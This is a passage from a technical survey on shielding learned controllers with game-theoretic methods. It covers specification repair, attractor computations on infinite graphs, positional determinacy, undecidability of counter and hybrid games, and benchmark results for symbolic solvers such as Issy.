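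In their example, a robot can reach a factory by a safe path or by a risky one on which it gets stuck half the time. If a success probability of 0.75 is enough, the starting state gets the number 0.25. Taking the risky path with probability $p$ gives an expected number of $p/2$, which must not exceed 0.25, so the robot may take that path at most half the time.

A budget like this suits risks that come up once. The delivery robot passes the junction repeatedly, and if it rides the lift with any fixed positive probability each time, it eventually crashes with probability 1. If the lift breaks down once in a thousand rides, limiting the robot to ten rides in total keeps the probability of a crash just under 1%, but then the arena has to include a ride counter.

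The prototype handled games with 257 to 34,645 states in a few seconds to about a minute, not counting the time to find an initial strategy. In a simulated hallway, a robot measured at each step how much wear each action would cause, then chose the mix of actions with the least wear among those the certificate allowed. Total wear was 40% lower than with the fixed initial strategy, and the guaranteed probability of success was the same, about 0.86. The fixed strategy is easy to beat because it ignored the measurements, but the result does show that the certificate leaves room for useful choices. Baier and colleagues have not yet used these certificates as shields for reinforcement learning, but plan to.

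### When the environment breaks the assumptions

A shield depends on an accurate arena. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) try to repair a wrong arena while the system runs. They write specifications in *GR(1)* (generalized reactivity of rank 1), a fragment of LTL in which a list of assumptions about the environment implies a list of guarantees by the controller. Both lists can contain rules for single steps and requirements that something happen infinitely often. The traffic assumption in the robot's Rabin game worked the same way, but GR(1) games are much easier to solve because they have polynomial-time algorithms.

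Their main example is a pump in a mine. It has to run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The engineer assumes that high water and methane never occur together, which makes the specification realizable. If both do occur, the two rules contradict each other and the shield has no permitted move. A monitor watches for violations of the assumptions. When it finds one, a logic-based learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened, and a synthesis tool checks whether the controller can still win. If it can't, the program also weakens the guarantees. In the mine, the new rule is to pump when the water is high unless there is methane.

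The agents trained in a mine where the assumption held and were tested in one where it did not. An ordinary shield that enforced both rules succeeded in every training run but in none of the tests. The adaptive shield succeeded in every test, with an average reward of −765, against −747 for the ordinary shield. A fixed controller built from the repaired rules also succeeded, but earned only −1,018.

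In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine's oxygen began to run out twice as fast as the shield assumed. Ordinary shields almost always failed, while the adaptive shield never let the oxygen run out. The reward with the adaptive shield still fell from 225 in training to 59. Two methods that learn safety through penalties and constraints also kept the submarine supplied, but they were so cautious that they earned only about 20.

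These success rates measure how often the agent satisfies the *repaired* guarantees, and a repair comes after the violation. If the robot's engineer had left out the edge from lift to crash, the monitor would detect the omission only when the lift broke down with the robot inside. The theorem that the current state always lies in the new winning region would still hold, but only because the repair may weaken the guarantee that the robot has just broken.

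The "liveness-preserving" shield in the title permits every move that stays in the winning region, so the agent can always still achieve its recurring goals. Georgescu and colleagues state that the shield doesn't force the agent to achieve them, so the robot could still wait at the dock forever. A template with live groups would rule that out.

Writing the assumptions down is useful even before anything goes wrong. When the researchers added the goal that high water must always clear eventually, the synthesis tool found the specification unrealizable, because methane could stay forever and keep the pump off. They had to add the assumption that the mine is free of methane for two steps in a row infinitely often. Without the check, that assumption would have remained implicit in the controller.

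### Distance to failure

The attractor computation produces stages as well as a winning region, and Hsain and Almuhammadi use the stages to compare designs before deployment. Their arena is a network of five computers under attack. The defender must never let the attacker damage or control both the database and its backup, and must keep at least three machines running. The attacker may destroy machines at most twice. The product of this arena with the automata has 150,000 positions, 100,000 of which already violate the defender's specification.

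The computation added 19,238 positions at stage 1, from which the attacker can force a violation in a single move, then 6,392, 256 and 384 at stages 2, 3 and 4. This left a winning region of 23,730 positions. Removing a forgotten link that bypasses the network's web server left stages 1 and 2 unchanged but shrank stages 3 and 4 to 224 and 288. So the link only matters for attacks that need at least three moves. The size of the winning region alone would not show this.

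Stages describe positions that the defender has already lost. If the arena is accurate, a shielded system that starts in the winning region never enters these positions. Stages become relevant if a fault pushes the system out of the region or someone switches the shield on late, because at a high stage an operator still has a few moves in which to intervene from outside the game.

The safety verdict doesn't show how well the system works within the winning region. Hsain and Almuhammadi trained an attacker and a shielded defender against each other on five versions of the network, all of which the game solver had certified as defensible. In a version with many more links, an average of 22.7% of the machines were free of intrusion, damage and quarantine, compared with 80.7% in the original version with the bypass removed. The winning regions of these two versions differ by only 548 positions.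 Neither defender ever violated its specification, but the first spent most of its time with a barely usable network. The safety verdicts hold against every attacker the model allows, whereas the percentages are estimates for one small network, because the learned attackers are not worst-case attackers.

### Is a shielded policy verified?

One can object that a shield verifies nothing, because the robot's network still outputs "lift" at the junction and the shield only keeps that output from reaching the motors.

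This is true of the network alone, but the theorem is about the network and shield together, and it holds for every network. If the robot always runs with its shield, whether it crashes depends on the combination, and the proof that it doesn't crash is as strong as a proof by model checking. Both kinds of proof depend on the same table of edges.

The difference matters when somebody uses the network without the shield, for instance by copying it to a robot in another building. It also matters for harms that the arena leaves out. A policy that makes bad choices the shield can detect may well make others that it can't, and the shield gives no protection against those. How often the shield replaces the policy's actions is useful evidence of this risk. In the mine, the adaptive shield replaced 19% of the agent's actions during the tests, so that agent was far from having learned the rules. The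 problem is harder for monitors of language-model agents, which a later section covers, because nobody has a complete arena for those agents.

On a finite arena, an engineer can use the same template to verify the policy on its own. If the policy never proposes an unsafe edge at any vertex it can reach, it is safe without the shield. A live group has the form of a Streett pair, with edges in place of vertices, so the component search from the previous section can check whether the policy already keeps using the group. The trained robot fails because of its lift ride. If the engineer replaces that one move, the robot passes every condition in the template for trying the crossing, and the shield never has to act again.

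Checking can be feasible even when shielding is not, because building a shield usually means solving the game on the whole arena, which may be too large. The full 10×10 collision avoidance model, for example, was too large for Storm. In such cases, an engineer could still base a shield on a smaller trap without bad vertices, but that shield would forbid some safe moves.

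## What remains true on infinite graphs

On a finite arena, the attractor computation always finishes and determines who wins from each vertex. On an infinite graph, if a parity objective uses finitely many priorities, then from each vertex one of the players still has a positional winning strategy. But the computation that finds the winner may never stop, and for many kinds of infinite arena no algorithm can determine who wins.

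### A robot with an unbounded load

Suppose the delivery robot starts at a loading bay, where the environment puts any number of parcels on it. The robot then delivers them one at a time. The arena has a vertex $v(n)$ for each number $n$ of parcels left, with an edge from $v(n)$ to $v(n-1)$. The environment owns another vertex, load, which has an edge to every $v(n)$. The target is $v(0)$, which has an edge to itself.

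In the controller's attractor to $v(0)$, each $v(n)$ enters at stage $n$. Load does not enter at any finite stage, because after stage $k$ it still has an edge to $v(k+1)$, which has not yet entered. Yet the robot finishes its deliveries whatever the environment does. If the construction stopped after the finite stages, the complement of the attractor would be {load}, which is not a trap for the controller because the environment has no edge from load to itself.

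The solution is to continue past the finite stages. *Ordinals* extend the natural numbers: after 0, 1, 2 and so on comes $\omega$, then $\omega+1$, $\omega+2$ and so on. Stage $\omega$ collects all the vertices found so far,

$$A_\omega = \bigcup_{k} A_k,$$

and contains every $v(n)$. All the edges from load now lead into the set, so load enters at stage $\omega+1$.

Ordinals can serve as stages because every strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite. The attractor strategy still lowers the stage with each move, so the play reaches the target. The complement is still a trap, because any set of ordinals has an upper bound even if it has no largest member. *Games with perfect information* (Muskalla, 2019) uses a similar example and also defines the attractor without stages, as the smallest set that contains the target and every vertex from which the player can force the next move into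 the set.

Stage $\omega+1$ means the robot will certainly finish, but nobody can say in advance how long it will take. Once the environment has loaded $n$ parcels, the robot needs $n$ more moves. If the environment can reload the robot once after the first round, the first loading vertex enters at stage $\omega \cdot 2 + 1$. If the environment first chooses the number of reloads, the vertex where it chooses enters at stage $\omega^2 + 1$.

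The vertex load is also an example of why a time limit is a poor test of liveness. A tester who stops every run after a million moves will fail a robot that received two million parcels, even though it would have finished. A natural number at each vertex can't measure the remaining distance either, because if the number has to drop with every move, its value at load must be greater than every natural number.

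### When the environment has finitely many moves

Load enters the attractor at no finite stage because the environment has infinitely many choices there. If the controller owned load, it could move directly to $v(0)$, and load would enter at stage 1. In general, if the environment has finitely many moves at each of its vertices, every vertex in the controller's attractor enters at a finite stage, even if the controller has infinitely many moves.

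To see why, fix a winning strategy for the controller from some vertex and draw the tree of all plays that follow it, cutting each branch where it reaches the target. Each node has finitely many children, because the strategy picks one move for the controller and the environment has finitely many moves. The tree has no infinite branch, because every play reaches the target. *König's lemma* states that such a tree is finite. If it were infinite, the root would have a child with infinitely many nodes below it, that child would have another such child, and so on, forming an infinite branch. The tree therefore has a longest branch, whose length bounds the waiting time.

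This covers a program that receives one of finitely many signals at each step, but not one that reads an arbitrary integer in a single step. Even where the lemma applies, the bound depends on the starting vertex. Without load, every $v(n)$ has the bound $n$, but no single bound works for all of them, and the attractor computation adds one vertex per round forever.

### Why parity games still have positional winners

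A play on an infinite graph may have no recurring vertex, so objectives have to refer to numbers or colours instead. If there are finitely many numbers, at least one recurs in every play.

Emerson and Jutla, and independently Mostowski, proved in 1991 that parity games with finitely many numbers have positional winning strategies on all graphs. Zielonka gave a simpler proof in 1998. The recursion for finite graphs removes a region and starts again, and on an infinite graph this may never end. Zielonka's shorter proof avoids the restarts by taking the whole region at once. As before, let $d$ be the highest number, $P$ the player who wins if $d$ recurs, and $Q$ the opponent. The proof is by induction on how many different numbers occur.

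1. Let $W$ be the set of all vertices from which $Q$ has a positional winning strategy. One positional strategy wins from all of $W$, as explained below.
2. The rest of the arena, $R$, is a trap for $Q$. If $Q$ could move from a vertex of $R$ into $W$, or if $P$ had to, that vertex would already be in $W$.
3. Inside $R$, take $P$'s attractor $A$ to the vertices with number $d$, using as many ordinal stages as necessary. The number $d$ does not occur in $R \setminus A$, so by induction every vertex there has a positional winner.
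4. $Q$ wins from no vertex of $R \setminus A$. From there, $P$ could escape only into $W$, where $Q$ also wins. So any vertex that $Q$ won would already be in $W$.
5. $P$ therefore wins from all of $R$, by combining the attractor strategy in $A$ with the strategy from the induction as in the finite recursion. At vertices with number $d$, it makes any move that stays in $R$.

Step 1 has to merge possibly infinitely many strategies. *Memoryless Determinacy of Infinite Parity Games* (Le Roux, 2018) does this by listing them in an order indexed by ordinals. At each vertex, $Q$ follows the earliest strategy on the list that wins from there. During a play, $Q$ can only switch to strategies earlier on the list, so $Q$ switches finitely often and then follows a single winning strategy forever.

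The argument does not give an algorithm, because Step 1 uses the set of all vertices that $Q$ wins positionally without giving a way to find them. Zielonka's other proof is more constructive, but it may need infinitely many stages for each number.

### Proofs without attractors

Later proofs show that the theorem does not depend on attractors. Le Roux splits every vertex with the highest number into two copies. One copy keeps the outgoing edges, and the other keeps the incoming edges and gets a self-loop. A play that reaches the second copy stays there, so the highest number no longer matters and induction applies. Le Roux remarks that the shorter of his two proofs still uses one of Zielonka's traps, though it does not define the concept.

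Another approach measures how close a player is to losing. Suppose the controller has a winning strategy, possibly with memory. Each history that can arise under it gets a list of ordinals, with one entry for each odd number, highest first. Each entry limits how many more times its number can occur before a higher number does. When different histories reach the same vertex, the controller copies the move from the history with the smallest list in dictionary order. The resulting strategy is positional. It still wins, because if the highest number to occur infinitely often were odd, the lists would eventually keep falling forever, which is impossible for ordinals.

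Ohlmann (2022), in *Characterizing Positionality in Games of Infinite Duration over Infinite Graphs*, turned this method into a general test. A graph is *universal* for an objective, up to a given size, if every graph within that size whose plays all satisfy the objective can be mapped into it. Ohlmann orders the universal graph's vertices so that there is always a smallest choice and requires the edges to respect the order. If such universal graphs exist for every size, the controller never needs memory. *Positional ω-regular languages* (2024) builds such a graph for parity from lists like those above. The converse also holds, and *Infinite lexicographic products of positional objectives* (2025) states the equivalence for every objective that does not depend on any finite beginning of a play. The universal trees behind the quasi-polynomial algorithms use the same idea on finite arenas.

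Bertrand and colleagues note that all their results on positional and finite-memory strategies for reachability, Büchi, parity, Rabin and Muller games also extend to infinite graphs. For example, a controller that has to visit both the dock and the crossing infinitely often still needs only one bit of memory, even if the building has infinitely many rooms.

### Infinitely many numbers or colours

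These bounds can fail when the objective involves infinitely many numbers. Grädel and Walukiewicz give a small example in *Positional Determinacy of Games with Infinitely Many Priorities*. The controller owns a vertex with number 0 and can move from it to a vertex with any odd number, whose only edge leads back. The controller wins if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even, or if there is no highest. It can win by visiting 1, 3, 5 and so on, so that only 0 recurs. A controller with finite memory uses only finitely many of these edges, so some odd number recurs and it loses.

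The choice between letting the highest or the lowest recurring number determine the winner is only a convention when there are finitely many numbers, but it matters when there are infinitely many. Grädel and Walukiewicz proved that if every vertex carries a natural number and the *lowest* recurring number determines the winner, both players have positional winning strategies on every graph. In their example, 0 recurs whatever the controller does, so every strategy wins under this rule.

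Even this result depends on putting the numbers on vertices. If we remove the 0, put the odd numbers on edges, and let the controller win when no number recurs, the controller again has to choose a new edge each time, which takes infinite memory. Ohlmann cites a theorem by Colcombet and Niwiński about objectives that are defined by edge labels and unaffected by finite beginnings. It states that, up to renaming the labels, only parity with finitely many numbers lets both players do without memory on every graph. On finite graphs, mean-payoff objectives also let both players do without memory.

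Muller objectives with infinitely many colours can also require infinite memory. Suppose a robot must visit each of infinitely many rooms around a hub infinitely often. It can visit room 1, then rooms 1 and 2, then rooms 1 to 3, and so on, but with finite memory it can visit only finitely many rooms. The Zielonka tree may not exist either. In the game where the highest recurring number determines the winner, the controller wins the set of all numbers. The environment wins {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2, 3} and ever larger finite sets, so there is no maximal set to be a child of the root.

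An LTL specification doesn't cause this problem, because its automaton has finitely many states and so uses finitely many numbers, even if the arena is infinite. The problem arises when the specification refers to an unbounded quantity, such as the height of a program's stack.

### A winning strategy that no program can follow

A positional strategy on an infinite graph is an infinite table, and there may be no program that computes it. A standard construction from computability theory gives a safety game in which no program computes a winning strategy, although one exists. All computer programs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At move $i$, the robot chooses a bit $b_i$. It crashes at move $k$ if, for some $i \leq k$, program $i$ halts on input $i$ within $k$ steps and outputs $b_i$.

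A computer can work out every edge of this arena, and the robot has only two choices at each vertex. The robot can win by choosing the bit that program $i$ does not output, or either bit if it outputs neither. But no program can compute a winning strategy. If program $e$ computed the robot's winning bits, then on input $e$ it would output $b_e$, and choosing that bit would eventually make the robot crash. Every learned policy runs on a computer, so training cannot produce one that wins unless the policy gets its bits from outside.

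A loss is easier to detect than safety. Suppose both players have finitely many moves at each vertex and the environment can force a crash. By König's lemma, applied to the environment's winning strategy, it can do so within some fixed number of moves, so a program that examines all plays of length 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually find the forced crash. If the robot is safe, the same search runs forever. Proving safety requires a trap, whose definition refers only to single moves and so works unchanged on infinite graphs.

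### Which infinite games an algorithm can solve

Many infinite arenas have a finite description, such as the text of a program. Whether an algorithm can solve the game depends on what the program can do with its unbounded data.

In a *pushdown* game, the only unbounded data is a stack, like the one that tracks a program's nested calls. Players can add or remove only the top symbol. Muskalla explains a reduction by Walukiewicz to a finite game that records only the program's state and the top symbol. Whenever a player adds a symbol, the controller predicts the set of states the program could be in when that symbol is removed. The environment can accept the prediction, choose one of those states, and continue from it with the old top symbol. Or it can challenge the prediction, in which case play continues until the new symbol is removed, and the controller wins if the program's state is then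 in the predicted set. A program with 20 states has about a million possible predictions. This exponential growth is unavoidable in general, because the problem is complete for exponential time.

*Timed* games have clocks that all run at the same speed. Moves can reset them to zero or compare them with whole numbers. If a program never compares its only clock with a number above 2, an algorithm has to distinguish only six cases: exactly 0, between 0 and 1, exactly 1, between 1 and 2, exactly 2, and above 2. With several clocks, the order of their fractional parts also matters, but the number of cases remains finite, so an algorithm can decide who wins.

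A *counter machine* has variables that hold natural numbers, and it can add 1, subtract 1 and test whether a variable is zero. Two counters are enough to simulate any computer program. An algorithm that decided whether the machine ever reaches a given state would therefore solve the halting problem, even when neither player has any choices. Muskalla points out that reachability games on these machines are still determined, because each vertex has finitely many edges. From every position, one of the players has a positional winning strategy, but no algorithm can always tell which player.

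*Counter nets* are counter machines without the zero test. If only one player has choices, an algorithm can decide whether that player can reach a given state. With two players and two counters, the problem becomes undecidable because the opponent can enforce a zero test. When a player claims that a counter is zero, the opponent may try to subtract 1. If this succeeds, the claim was false and the player who made it loses.

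A *hybrid* system combines discrete modes with real-valued variables that change continuously and may jump when the mode changes. Such a variable can store a counter value $n$ as $2^{-n}$. Halving the variable adds 1 to the counter, doubling it subtracts 1, and comparing it with 1 tests for zero. Two of these variables can simulate a two-counter machine, so reachability is undecidable for hybrid systems in general.

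| Arena | One player has choices | Both players have choices |
|---|---|---|
| Pushdown | decidable | decidable |
| Timed | decidable | decidable |
| Counter net, two counters | decidable | undecidable |
| Counter machine, two counters | undecidable | undecidable |
| General hybrid system | undecidable | undecidable |

The table covers reaching a given state or keeping the opponent from reaching it. Fixing a policy moves the problem from the last column to the middle one, provided the policy uses only a finite part of the state. On a counter net, if the policy depends only on the program's state and not on the counters, an algorithm can check whether the environment can force a crash, although no algorithm can decide in general whether a safe policy exists. If the policy is a neural network that takes the counters as input, the closed loop may no longer be a counter net.

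The problem is usually undecidable for a learned policy that interacts with an ordinary program, because most programs have at least two integer variables that they can change and compare with zero. It is also usually undecidable for a policy that controls a physical system, unless the relevant physics reduces to something like clocks. Holding the policy fixed doesn't make the problem decidable in either case. A neural network that computes with exact real numbers can cause undecidability by itself, as a later section explains.

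Infinite arenas can be useful models even though real computers have finite memory and no robot can store $2^{-1000}$ exactly in the position of an arm. A program with ten 64-bit variables has a finite arena, but its $2^{640}$ combinations of values are far too many to list. Treating the variables as unbounded integers can make verification easier, because a short formula such as $x \geq 0$ can describe infinitely many states. Undecidability only rules out an algorithm that succeeds on every arena of a given kind, and methods that work with such formulas often terminate in practice.

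## Computing attractors symbolically over program variables

An attractor computation can work on formulas instead of lists of vertices. For example, for the robot with an unbounded load, the formula $n \geq 1$ describes every vertex with a parcel left to deliver. A single round can then add infinitely many vertices, but the computation may still never terminate. Much of the recent research tries to prevent this nontermination.

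### One backward step as a formula

*Solving Infinite-State Games via Acceleration (Full Version)* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2023) represents the arena as a program. The program has finitely many *locations*, comparable to lines of code, and finitely many variables, which can hold any integer or real number. A vertex consists of a location and a value for each variable. In each round, the environment chooses the inputs, and then the controller picks one of the updates the program allows.

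A set $X$ of vertices becomes a list with one formula $X(l)$ for each location $l$. The controller can force the next vertex into $X$ from those vertices at $l$ that satisfy

$$\mathrm{Pre}_C(X)(l) = \forall i.\ \bigvee_{(g,\,u,\,l')} \bigl(g \wedge X(l')[u]\bigr).$$

Here $i$ stands for the inputs, and the disjunction runs over the transitions out of $l$, each with a condition $g$, an update $u$ and a next location $l'$. The expression $X(l')[u]$ is $X(l')$ with every variable replaced by its updated value. The formula holds when, for every input, there is an allowed update that leads into $X$. For the environment, there must instead be an input after which every allowed update leads into $X$.

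In this formula, the quantifier over all the environment's moves replaces the finite algorithm's counters, and the substitution replaces its predecessor lists. For example, an update that lowers $x$ by 1 leads into $x \leq 42$ from exactly those vertices where $x - 1 \leq 42$.

To keep the formulas manageable, the solver tries after each round to rewrite the result without "for every $i$", a step called *quantifier elimination*. There are algorithms that do this for linear arithmetic, which allows addition, comparison and multiplication by constants, but not multiplication of two variables. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which looks for values that make a formula true, then checks whether the round has added anything.

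### A countdown that never ends

In Heim and Dimitrova's main example, the controller has to get from a location called loop to one called goal. The only program variable is an integer $x$. In each round the environment picks an integer $i$. If $x \leq 42$ or $i = 0$, the play moves to goal. Otherwise the controller adds $i$ to $x$ or subtracts it, and the play stays in loop.

The controller wins from every $x$. It adds negative inputs and subtracts positive ones, so $x$ falls by at least 1 per round until the play moves to goal. The attractor computation, however, starts with $x \leq 42$ for loop, and its next round gives

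$$\forall i.\ (x \leq 42 \,\vee\, i = 0 \,\vee\, x + i \leq 42 \,\vee\, x - i \leq 42),$$

which simplifies to $x \leq 43$. After that come $x \leq 44$, $x \leq 45$ and so on. Every $x$ has a finite stage, but there is always another one to add.

### Acceleration lemmas

A person looking at this game would say that $x$ keeps falling, so it must get down to 42 at some point. Heim and Dimitrova turn this kind of argument into an *acceleration lemma*, which consists of three formulas:

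- The *base* describes where the argument ends, here $x \leq 42$.
- The *step* relates the values at one visit to a location to the values at the next, here $x' < x$.
- The *conclusion* describes where the argument applies, here to every $x$.

In a valid lemma, every infinite sequence that starts in the conclusion and always follows the step must eventually reach the base. A step from a point in the conclusion but outside the base must stay in the conclusion.

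The lemma is a fact about numbers and not yet about the game. To apply it at a location, the solver first checks that the base is already in the attractor. It then checks that, from every vertex in the conclusion, the controller can either return to the location with the step satisfied or enter the attractor found so far. This second check is a small game in its own right, the *loop game*. The solver splits the location into a starting copy and an end copy, stores the starting value of $x$ as $e$, and computes the controller's attractor to the end copy with $x < e$. For the countdown it gets

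$$\forall i.\ (i \neq 0 \wedge x > 42) \rightarrow (x + i < e \,\vee\, x - i < e).$$

With $e = x$ this always holds, because either $i$ or $-i$ is negative. The solver adds every value of $x$ at once, and the computation stops because the next round changes nothing. The loop game also supplies the controller's code, which saves $x$, reads $i$, adds $i$ to $x$ if the result is smaller than the saved value, and subtracts it otherwise.

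Software verification has long used similar shortcuts for loops, but there the program runs the loop by itself, while in a game the controller must be able to enforce the loop. If we delete the exit for $i = 0$, the program still contains a loop that can lower $x$, but the environment can play 0 forever, so the controller wins only where $x \leq 42$.

To find lemmas, the 2023 method leaves the three formulas as unknowns, collects the conditions they must satisfy, and uses an SMT solver to fill them in. It searches for lemmas in which a weighted sum of the variables, with weights $-1$, 0 or 1, falls by at least a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ at each step. Such a sum is a ranking function, a kind of proof covered in a later section. The fixed amount matters for real numbers because a value that falls by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on decreases forever but never loses more than 1 in total.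 Heim and Dimitrova prove that whenever the accelerated computation stops, it returns exactly the attractor. The computation may still run forever, and they note that it is hard to say for which games it stops.

Büchi games need a second kind of acceleration. Suppose each delivery uses one unit of a battery that the robot cannot recharge. The robot can't deliver forever, but the Büchi algorithm would remove the vertices with charge 0, then 1, then 2, without end. An ordinary acceleration lemma doesn't help, because the environment can't force the robot to use its battery. The robot could park instead, although it would lose that way too. Heim and Dimitrova therefore also accelerate the outer loop of the algorithm, which only requires that every return to the target lowers the charge.

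### Solving small parts in advance

In a large program, the loop game can involve the whole arena, and the solver has to find a lemma among many irrelevant variables. Schmuck, Heim and colleagues solve small parts of the game first and store the results (*Localized Attractor Computations for Infinite-State Games (Full Version)*, 2024).

In their example, the environment asks a robot for some number of samples. The robot drives to a mine, may leave only once it has collected enough, and must return to its base infinitely often. It can collect at least one sample per move in the mine, so an acceleration lemma shows that it can always get enough. The argument does not depend on the robot's position coordinate, so the solver stores the result with a list of the variables that stay unchanged. If the main computation later finds that the robot wins in the mine when it is at position 12 and has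 enough samples, the solver infers from the stored result that being at position 12 in the mine is sufficient.

The method uses strategy templates to decide which parts of the program to solve. It builds a finite abstraction of the game from the comparisons in the program and computes a template for that abstraction. A player may have to make progress at the edges in the template's live groups and at the alternatives to its co-live edges, so the method solves the parts of the program around those edges.

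On 33 new benchmark games, this approach solved 26 within 30 minutes each, and the earlier accelerated solver solved three. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the researchers designed the games to need local arguments. Judging by the times, the number of variables seems to limit the method more than program length does. A chain of tasks with 63 locations but only three variables took 28 minutes. In another family of chains, the time rose from 128 seconds with six variables to 411 with seven and 1,465 with eight, and the version with nine timed out.

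### Building lemmas from simpler ones

Some games need an argument that can't be expressed with a single decreasing quantity. *Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games (Full Version)* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2026) gives an example with two integers, $x$ and $y$, in which the controller must bring $y$ to 0 or below. In each round, the environment picks an integer $i$ and a bit $b$. If $x \leq 0$ or $b$ is true, the controller can lower $y$ by 1, but $x$ then takes the value $i$. Otherwise, $y$ stays the same and the controller can lower $x$.

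Every time $y$ falls, the environment can make $x$ arbitrarily large. The controller still wins, because $x$ then falls until $y$ can fall again, and $y$ never rises.

If the environment can limit each decrease of $x$ to 1, computing the attractor requires the ordinal stages from the previous section. All vertices with $y = 1$ have finite stages, but the stages grow with $x$. From a vertex with $y = 2$, the environment chooses $x$ after the next decrease of $y$, so these vertices enter the attractor only after stage $\omega$. Those with $y = 3$ enter after $\omega \cdot 2$, and so on. Even infinitely many rounds of the plain iteration would add only vertices with $y \leq 1$.

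The 2026 method adds a fourth formula to each lemma, called *stay*, for moves that neither make nor lose progress. A sequence now has to satisfy the step infinitely often and may satisfy *stay* the rest of the time. The solver can therefore combine simple lemmas, each about one inequality. In the example, it starts with one lemma in which $y$ falls and another in which $x$ falls.

Their intersection is a lemma in which every step lowers one variable without raising the other. The controller can't enforce this, because the environment can keep $b$ true and choose larger and larger values of $i$. The solver therefore combines the lemma for $y$ with the intersection in dictionary order. A move now counts as progress if $y$ falls, whatever happens to $x$, or if $x$ falls and $y$ does not rise. The controller can enforce that, and the attractor computation ends.

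The solver takes its first candidate lemmas from the inequalities in the target. For each candidate, it computes the condition under which the controller can enforce one step. If the condition doesn't hold everywhere, the solver either restricts the lemma to where it does or looks for another lemma that shows how the controller can make the condition hold.

A second addition, the *enforcement summary*, avoids repeated work. Heim and Dimitrova put the two-variable countdown inside a Büchi game with a third variable $c$, which has to stay at $-200$ or above for the play to continue. The Büchi algorithm checks whether the controller can finish the countdown with $c \geq -200$, then with $c \geq -199$, and so on about 200 times. The countdown never changes $c$, so the same argument works each time, but without a summary the solver would look for a new lemma in every round. The summary leaves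 the target open and records once that the controller can finish the countdown with $c$ unchanged. The solver then inserts each new target into it.

Summaries cut the solver's time from 282 to 62 seconds on a benchmark with a long Büchi loop, and from 784 to 121 seconds on a longer version. But computing summaries also takes time, and this made the solver time out on several other benchmarks, including one that took only 63 seconds without them.

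### How much the tools can solve

Heim and Dimitrova built the new technique into Issy, their open-source solver, and ran it without summaries on 239 benchmarks from the literature. Each run had one processor core, 6 GB of memory and 20 minutes. They compared it with two older configurations of Issy and with three other tools, two of which could run only some of the benchmarks.

| Tool | Benchmarks it could run | Solved | Solved by no other entry |
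|---|---|---|---|
| Issy with modular lemmas | 239 | 195 | 13 |
| Standard Issy | 239 | 191 | 3 |
| Issy without acceleration | 239 | 113 | 1 |
| MuVal | 239 | 84 | 4 |
| Syntheos | 180 | 47 | 0 |
| sweap | 206 | 20 | 6 |

The 191 for standard Issy is the number left after subtracting its 32 timeouts and 16 runs without a result.

Acceleration brings the largest gain, with 78 more games solved. Modular lemmas add only four to the total, but they change which games the solver can handle. The 13 games that only the modular version solved include all eight smart-home controllers from the 2024 benchmarks, three of which the method with stored attractors had failed to solve.

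The results for the other tools are a poor guide to how well they perform on problems written for them, because Heim and Dimitrova translated benchmarks automatically between the tools' input languages. For example, sweap's language has no unbounded inputs, so the translation spreads a single integer over several moves. Of sweap's 206 runs, 127 ended with an error or ran out of memory.

Harder games are easy to construct. The modular version solved one new benchmark, nested-x-y-z, in 39 seconds, but no tool solved the same benchmark with a fourth variable. Producing a strategy can also take far longer than deciding who wins. On one benchmark, the decision took 1 second and the strategy took 353. A safety shield avoids this extra time.

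### Learning a trap from counterexamples

Any trap for the environment proves safety if it contains the starting vertices and no bad ones. In *Learning-Based Synthesis of Safety Controllers* (Neider and Markgraf, 2019), a learning algorithm guesses such a trap, and a "teacher" built on an SMT solver checks each guess. If the guess is wrong, the teacher returns a starting vertex that the guess omits, a bad vertex that it includes, or a vertex whose edges break one of the two conditions for a trap.

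Their example is a robot on a line, with a real number as its position. It moves one unit left or right in every turn. The controller decides when the robot is in $[0,1)$, $[2,3)$ and every second interval after that, and the environment decides in the intervals between. The robot starts somewhere in $[0,1)$ and must never go below 0. The learner's guesses might go like this:

| Guess | Teacher's objection |
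|---|---|
| the empty set | 0 is a starting position |
| the whole line | $-1$ is unsafe |
| $[0,1)$ | from 0 the controller has to leave the set |
| $[0,2)$ | from 1 the environment can move to 2 |
| $[0,3)$ | none |

The set $[0,3)$ proves that the robot can stay safe, but a shield that kept the robot inside this set would be stricter than necessary, since every position from 0 upwards is winning.

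The learner represents its guesses as decision trees, which apply a series of simple comparisons such as $x < 3$. If some decision tree describes a suitable trap, the method eventually finds one. The method requires every vertex to have finitely many outgoing edges, because an objection about a vertex's edges lists all its successors.

The tool solved 10 of 12 games within 15 minutes each. The other two were versions of the Cinderella game. In every round, a stepmother distributes one unit of water among five buckets and Cinderella empties two neighbouring ones; she loses if a bucket overflows. A rival tool, CONSYNTH, solved the version with larger buckets in 765 seconds, but a user had to supply the rough form of the strategy as a template with five states. With a sixth state it took 1,210 seconds, and with a seventh it had not finished after 48 hours. Relying on user-supplied templates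 is therefore risky, because it is hard to know the right one before solving the game.

### Shields over numbers

A winning region expressed as a formula can also serve as a shield, without a lookup table. The shield computes the vertex that the proposed move would lead to and evaluates the formula there. If the formula is false, the shield searches for another move that makes it true.

Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, start from a temporal-logic specification whose basic statements are numerical comparisons. In their first example, the environment chooses an integer $x$ at every step, and the controller then chooses an integer $y$. If $x < 2$, then $y > 1$ must hold at the next step, and if $x \geq 2$, then $y < x$ must hold at the current step.

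An earlier method, *Boolean abstraction*, turns this into a game on a finite arena. It replaces every comparison with a true-or-false variable and adds a formula for the combinations that each player can bring about. If $x = 2$, for instance, the controller can make exactly one of $y > 1$ and $y < x$ true. The translation preserves whether the specification is realizable because each comparison in this logic concerns the values at a single moment. But in the countdown, the next $x$ depends on the present one, and a few true-or-false variables can't record how far $x$ still has to fall.

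As with the earlier shields, the trained policy stays outside the game, so the size of its network doesn't matter. Rodríguez and colleagues cite several earlier shields over continuous data, including those by Corsi and colleagues (2024) and Kim and colleagues (2025).

Often, though, the specification is unrealizable, so no shield exists. The environment then has a winning strategy, but it can be hard to read as an automaton, so Rodríguez and colleagues look for a shorter explanation. In the example, the environment plays $x = 1$ and then $x = 2$. The first move requires $y > 1$ at the next step and the second requires $y < 2$, and no integer satisfies both. An engineer can see the problem from these two moves. Allowing $y$ to be a real number, for example, makes the specification realizable, because the controller can always answer 1.5.

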